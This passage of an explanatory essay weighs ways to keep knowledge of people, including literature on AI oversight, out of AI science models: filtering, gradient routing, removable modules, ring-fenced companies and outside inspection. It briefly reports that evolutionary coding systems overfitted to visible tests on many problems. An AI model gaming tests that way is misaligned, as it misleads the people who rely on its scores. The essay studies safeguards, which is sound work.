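A classifier can learn to recognise medical writing by its vocabulary, but knowledge of people is in almost everything that people write. A list of terms about dangerous biology matched 8 per cent of documents, while a list containing "want", "think" and "believe" would probably match most of the prose on the web.

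Filtering worked for O'Brien and colleagues, but other researchers had found that removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to misuse. O'Brien's group suspects that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, and fails for general tendencies that a model can show without knowing anything precise. Knowledge of people includes both. A developer could remove the research on persuasion, and perhaps everything written about how engineers supervise AI, but it could hardly remove the everyday understanding that people act on what they believe.

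A model acquires some of that understanding early. Psychologists test for it in children with stories about false beliefs. Someone puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room, and someone else moves the toy to a box. To predict where the first person will look, a child has to track what that person believes as well as where the toy is. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the OLMo 2 language models began to beat chance on such stories after seeing 12.5 per cent of their training data. That was about 25 times as much data as they had needed for basic grammatical skills, but the ability came from ordinary training with no special lessons about people. Some of the success may come from having read the standard stories, and the study suggests training models on text that excludes them.

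Even small leaks into the training data matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a sentence of it. Scientific papers mention what other researchers think far more often than English web pages quote French.

A filter strict enough to stop all this would remove most of the text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compares training on a sample of 670 million tokens from the web with training on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million weights eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the same could happen for a collection of 240 trillion tokens at around 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly 500,000 times what Google used to train the Gemma model behind TxGemma, so the effect is still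 some way off at full scale. The filters selected for quality, and the tests measured how well the models predicted general and educational text, so the result doesn't show how much worse a science model would be if it were trained without novels. It does suggest that a large model can learn something from nearly any text, and that it would lose something if most of the text were removed.

A developer could remove only expert knowledge of people from the model, such as clinical psychology, sales technique and the literature on AI oversight. The model would still represent a chemist as having beliefs, but it would contain less information about how to change them. This may well be worth doing, but it is a weaker restriction than the one Kumar and Garrabrant wanted.

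### Putting the knowledge where it can be removed

Another method, *gradient routing*, lets the model read everything but controls where it stores what it learns. Training adjusts a network's weights a little after each batch of text. With gradient routing, text on an unwanted subject mainly or only adjusts weights that the developer has set aside, and the developer switches those weights off after training. Unlearning, by contrast, starts after the knowledge has spread through the network.

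In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a version of this method to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. The method slowed the learning of other subjects by 6 per cent. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology to relearn what it had lost, compared with 13 million for a model treated with a standard unlearning method. A model trained on strictly filtered data also needed 92 million, but the filter had removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment along with biology.

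Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their network has a large core and a small module for each sensitive subject. In each layer that has modules, the output is

h(out) = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h),

where h is the input, E₁ is the core, the other E's are modules, and each m is 1 if the developer switches that module on and 0 if not. One training run therefore yields many models. The researchers tested modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and the results stayed close to those of separately filtered models at sizes up to 5 billion weights. Training five filtered models separately would have taken five times as much computing.

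This method could suit a hybrid developer very well. It could train one network, sell it as an assistant with the module for people switched on, and use it for science with the module off. The method also tolerates poor labels, which matters because nobody could label every sentence that reveals something about people. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, an ordinary filter left the model about as good at the unwanted subjects as an unfiltered model 85 per cent of the way through training, compared with 60 per cent for modules. They suspect that once a module has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on its subject mostly adjusts that module too.

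But Roland and colleagues' four sensitive subjects together made up 1 per cent of the training data, and each module was a tenth the size of the core. For a science model the proportions would be nearly reversed, because most of the text would involve people and only a small part would cover the science. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied routing to larger models, with up to 32 billion weights, but only in small additions to a network that had finished its main training. That can contain unwanted behaviour the model learns late, but it can't remove what the original network had already learned about people.

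### Evolutionary search without an assistant

A developer could replace Gemini in AlphaEvolve with a model that has less knowledge about people. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, worked with small code models. But Google made the main one, Codey, by training its general model PaLM 2 further on code, so Codey may have kept much of PaLM 2's knowledge about people.

In a more recent comparison, the open-source system *CodeEvolve* matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems, but needed Gemini 2.5 for two of them. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, a coding model that anyone can download, it beat AlphaEvolve on three. On the other six, its results were worse than AlphaEvolve's by between 0.04 per cent, on a problem about spacing points evenly, and about 8 per cent, on an inequality from mathematical analysis. CodeEvolve did even worse on that inequality with Gemini, so AlphaEvolve's advantage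 there can't be due only to having a general assistant.

The best runs on all nine problems cost about $110 in total with Qwen and $514 with Gemini. A developer that switched to a small coding model would save money and lose some results. But Qwen3-Coder also takes instructions in English and was trained on a good deal of human writing. A stricter separation would use a model trained on code with the comments removed, and the scientist would have to state the problem entirely as a program. AlphaEvolve did worse on two problems when its prompts left out the background, so this would probably worsen results.

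How much the developer would lose by keeping the two apart depends on what the language model contributes. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four similar systems. The most common type of edit changed numerical settings in the program, which an ordinary optimisation method can do without any language. About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. But the edits most likely to raise the score brought in an outside software library, made the program more efficient or changed its structure. Those edits require knowledge of programming, but not obviously of psychology.

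The same study gives a reason not to rely too heavily on automatic tests, whose flaws would remain if a code model replaced the assistant. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from a set of programming contests on hidden test cases. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems checked, meaning that they had adapted to the visible tests at the expense of the hidden ones.

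### Subsidiaries, spin-outs and ring-fences

A company can also make one of the businesses a subsidiary with its own accounts and directors, but the parent usually appoints those directors and can replace them. DeepMind remained a separate British company under Google, but this did not keep the AlphaFold team together. Isomorphic Labs is somewhat better protected because outside investors own part of it and would object if Alphabet took its money or staff.

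A spin-out separates the two more fully. Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean left Google to found, plans to build AI for machine learning, science and engineering. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced that the company had raised $1.2 billion from investors including Alphabet. This is 60 times the estimated cost of AlphaFold 2. It would pay the company's 43 staff $400,000 a year each for about 70 years, so the investors must expect most of it to go on computing and hiring. Alphabet can't take this money back if Gemini has a crisis, but it would cover only about 15 to 35 per cent of the $3.5 billion to $8 billion in computing that a general scientific reasoner might need.

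Discovery Loop's independence does not make its systems restricted. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* that the company wants AI agents to propose experiments, run them and learn from the results, beginning with its own machine-learning research. Such agents normally use language models, and progress in machine learning would help assistants as much as science. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, which means its charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh against profit. It aims to bring the benefits of science to the world faster. Another company could bar itself in its charter from ever using an assistant's weights or outputs, although its shareholders could later vote to change that.

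Banks and utilities offer a model for stronger protection. A *ring-fence* is a set of rules that keeps one part of a group safe from the others. Since 2019, the largest British banks have had to hold household deposits in a separate company from their investment banking. The company holding the deposits must have its own board and deal with the rest of the group as it would with outside firms. Oncor, which runs power lines in Texas, shows that such rules can work. After private-equity firms bought its parent with borrowed money in 2007, Oncor had a mostly independent board, limits on the dividends it could pay and no liability for its parent's debts. The parent went bankrupt in 2014, but Oncor stayed out of the bankruptcy and kept operating.

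Oncor had electricity customers to bring in money, though, so its ring-fence only had to keep money from leaving. A science laboratory would need a source of money, and the developer could give it an endowment. A team of 17 costs $6.8 million a year, so a fund that spends 4 per cent of its value annually would need $170 million to pay them indefinitely. That is about 0.1 per cent of Alphabet's yearly operating profit. The fund would stop managers from cutting the budget, but researchers could still leave for a better offer from the assistant team.

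A financial ring-fence also does not keep knowledge of people out of the science AI. Rules to do that would have to cover weights, training data and the outputs of other models, and an independent party would have to approve any exception.

| Arrangement | Does it protect the money? | Does it protect the restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary | Only while the parent agrees | Not by itself |
| Spin-out | Yes, until the money runs out | No, since the new company decides what to build |
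| Financial ring-fence with an endowment | Yes | No |
| Rules on weights, data and outputs | No | Yes, if somebody can check them |

### How could an outsider check?

An inspector could begin with a record of the training data. Before training starts, the developer can compute a digital fingerprint of every file and give the inspector the list. If anyone later changes a file, its fingerprint will no longer match the one on the list. But the list doesn't prove that the developer trained only on those files.

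For a small system, the inspector can simply repeat the training. Doing this for one AlphaFold 2 model would cost about $34,000 at public prices, which is probably less than the inspector's fee. For a large system, the developer could save the weights at regular intervals, and the inspector could choose a few intervals at random and repeat only those, using the declared data. If a fraction f of the intervals included undeclared data, the chance of catching at least one in n checks would be

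1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5 per cent of the intervals contained undeclared data, an inspector who made 60 checks would find some of it about 95 per cent of the time. This assumes that checking an interval with undeclared data always reveals it. In practice, two runs rarely match exactly, because chips can round numbers differently. The inspector therefore has to allow small differences, and a little hidden text might not produce a difference larger than those.

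The ancestry of the weights is easier to check. If the developer trained from scratch, the first saved weights should be random numbers. An inspector with access to the assistant could also compare the two models directly. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to the original's, while the weights of networks that started from different random numbers look unrelated. A developer could disguise the resemblance by rearranging the network, but it would have to do so deliberately. Subliminal learning, which is strongest between models with a common origin, might be another test for models that produce text, although a positive result wouldn't prove a breach.

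Finally, the inspector can test whether the system reasons about people. AlphaFold hardly needs such a test, because its inputs and outputs are molecules. The inspector could ask a language model questions about false-belief stories, or ask it to predict which of two reports a reviewer would prefer. The questions need careful design, because a model can appear to know something it doesn't. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on their original biology test, where guessing would score 25.

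Hidden knowledge is a bigger problem than lucky guessing, as Lee and colleagues showed with their bilingual model. The inspector should therefore fine-tune a copy of the science model on a fixed amount of text about people and measure how quickly it improves. Roland and colleagues did this with 512 passages for each of their sensitive subjects. To interpret the result, the inspector also needs a similar model that was certainly never trained on text about people, but no such large language model exists.

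An assistant's weights are also among its owner's most valuable secrets. A developer might let a government institute inspect them on its own premises, but it is unlikely to send them to a university. The restricted model is easier to share, and publishing its weights and training data would let anybody search them for knowledge about people.

### The price of separation

In the earlier invented example, a science system costs 12 on its own and earns 4, so it needs 8 in support from somewhere. The assistant can provide support as savings from shared inputs or as cash:

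12 − 4 = savings + cash.

Sharing everything saved 6. Suppose that 4 of this comes from the weights, 1 from staff and 1 from computers.

| What the science system shares | Saving | Cash needed | Cash as a share of support | Does the restriction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, staff and computers | 6 | 2 | 25% | No |
| Staff and computers | 2 | 6 | 75% | Mostly |
| Computers | 1 | 7 | 88% | Yes |
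| Nothing | 0 | 8 | 100% | Yes, if the developer wants it to |

On these numbers, a system that keeps the restriction is supported mainly with cash. This holds whenever most of the saving comes from the weights. Sharing computers is a partial exception because it safely saves a little money. The condition in the last row is also necessary, because a separate laboratory could choose to read the whole web.

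A narrow system like AlphaFold 2 costs so little to build that losing the saving from adapting the assistant hardly matters, but for a general scientific reasoner it matters much more. Suppose the reasoner costs 100 to build from scratch, as much as the assistant, and earns 20, so it needs 80 in cash. If adapting the assistant instead took 0.5% of its original cost, the same share as for TxGemma, the developer would spend 0.5 and make a profit of 19.5 on the same sales. A developer would have to care a great deal about the restriction to build from scratch.

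Removable modules are the best hope of avoiding this choice. If they slowed an $800 million training run by the 6 per cent that Shilov and colleagues measured, they would add $48 million to its cost. That is more than the whole cost of AlphaFold 2, so nobody would spend it on a protein predictor. It would be well worth spending on a general reasoner, because the science system could share nearly all of the assistant's training and still leave out what the assistant learns about people. But Roland and colleagues warn that if two abilities overlap heavily, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. Scientific reasoning may overlap with knowledge of people in this way, since a language model learns it largely by reading people's attempts to convince each other.
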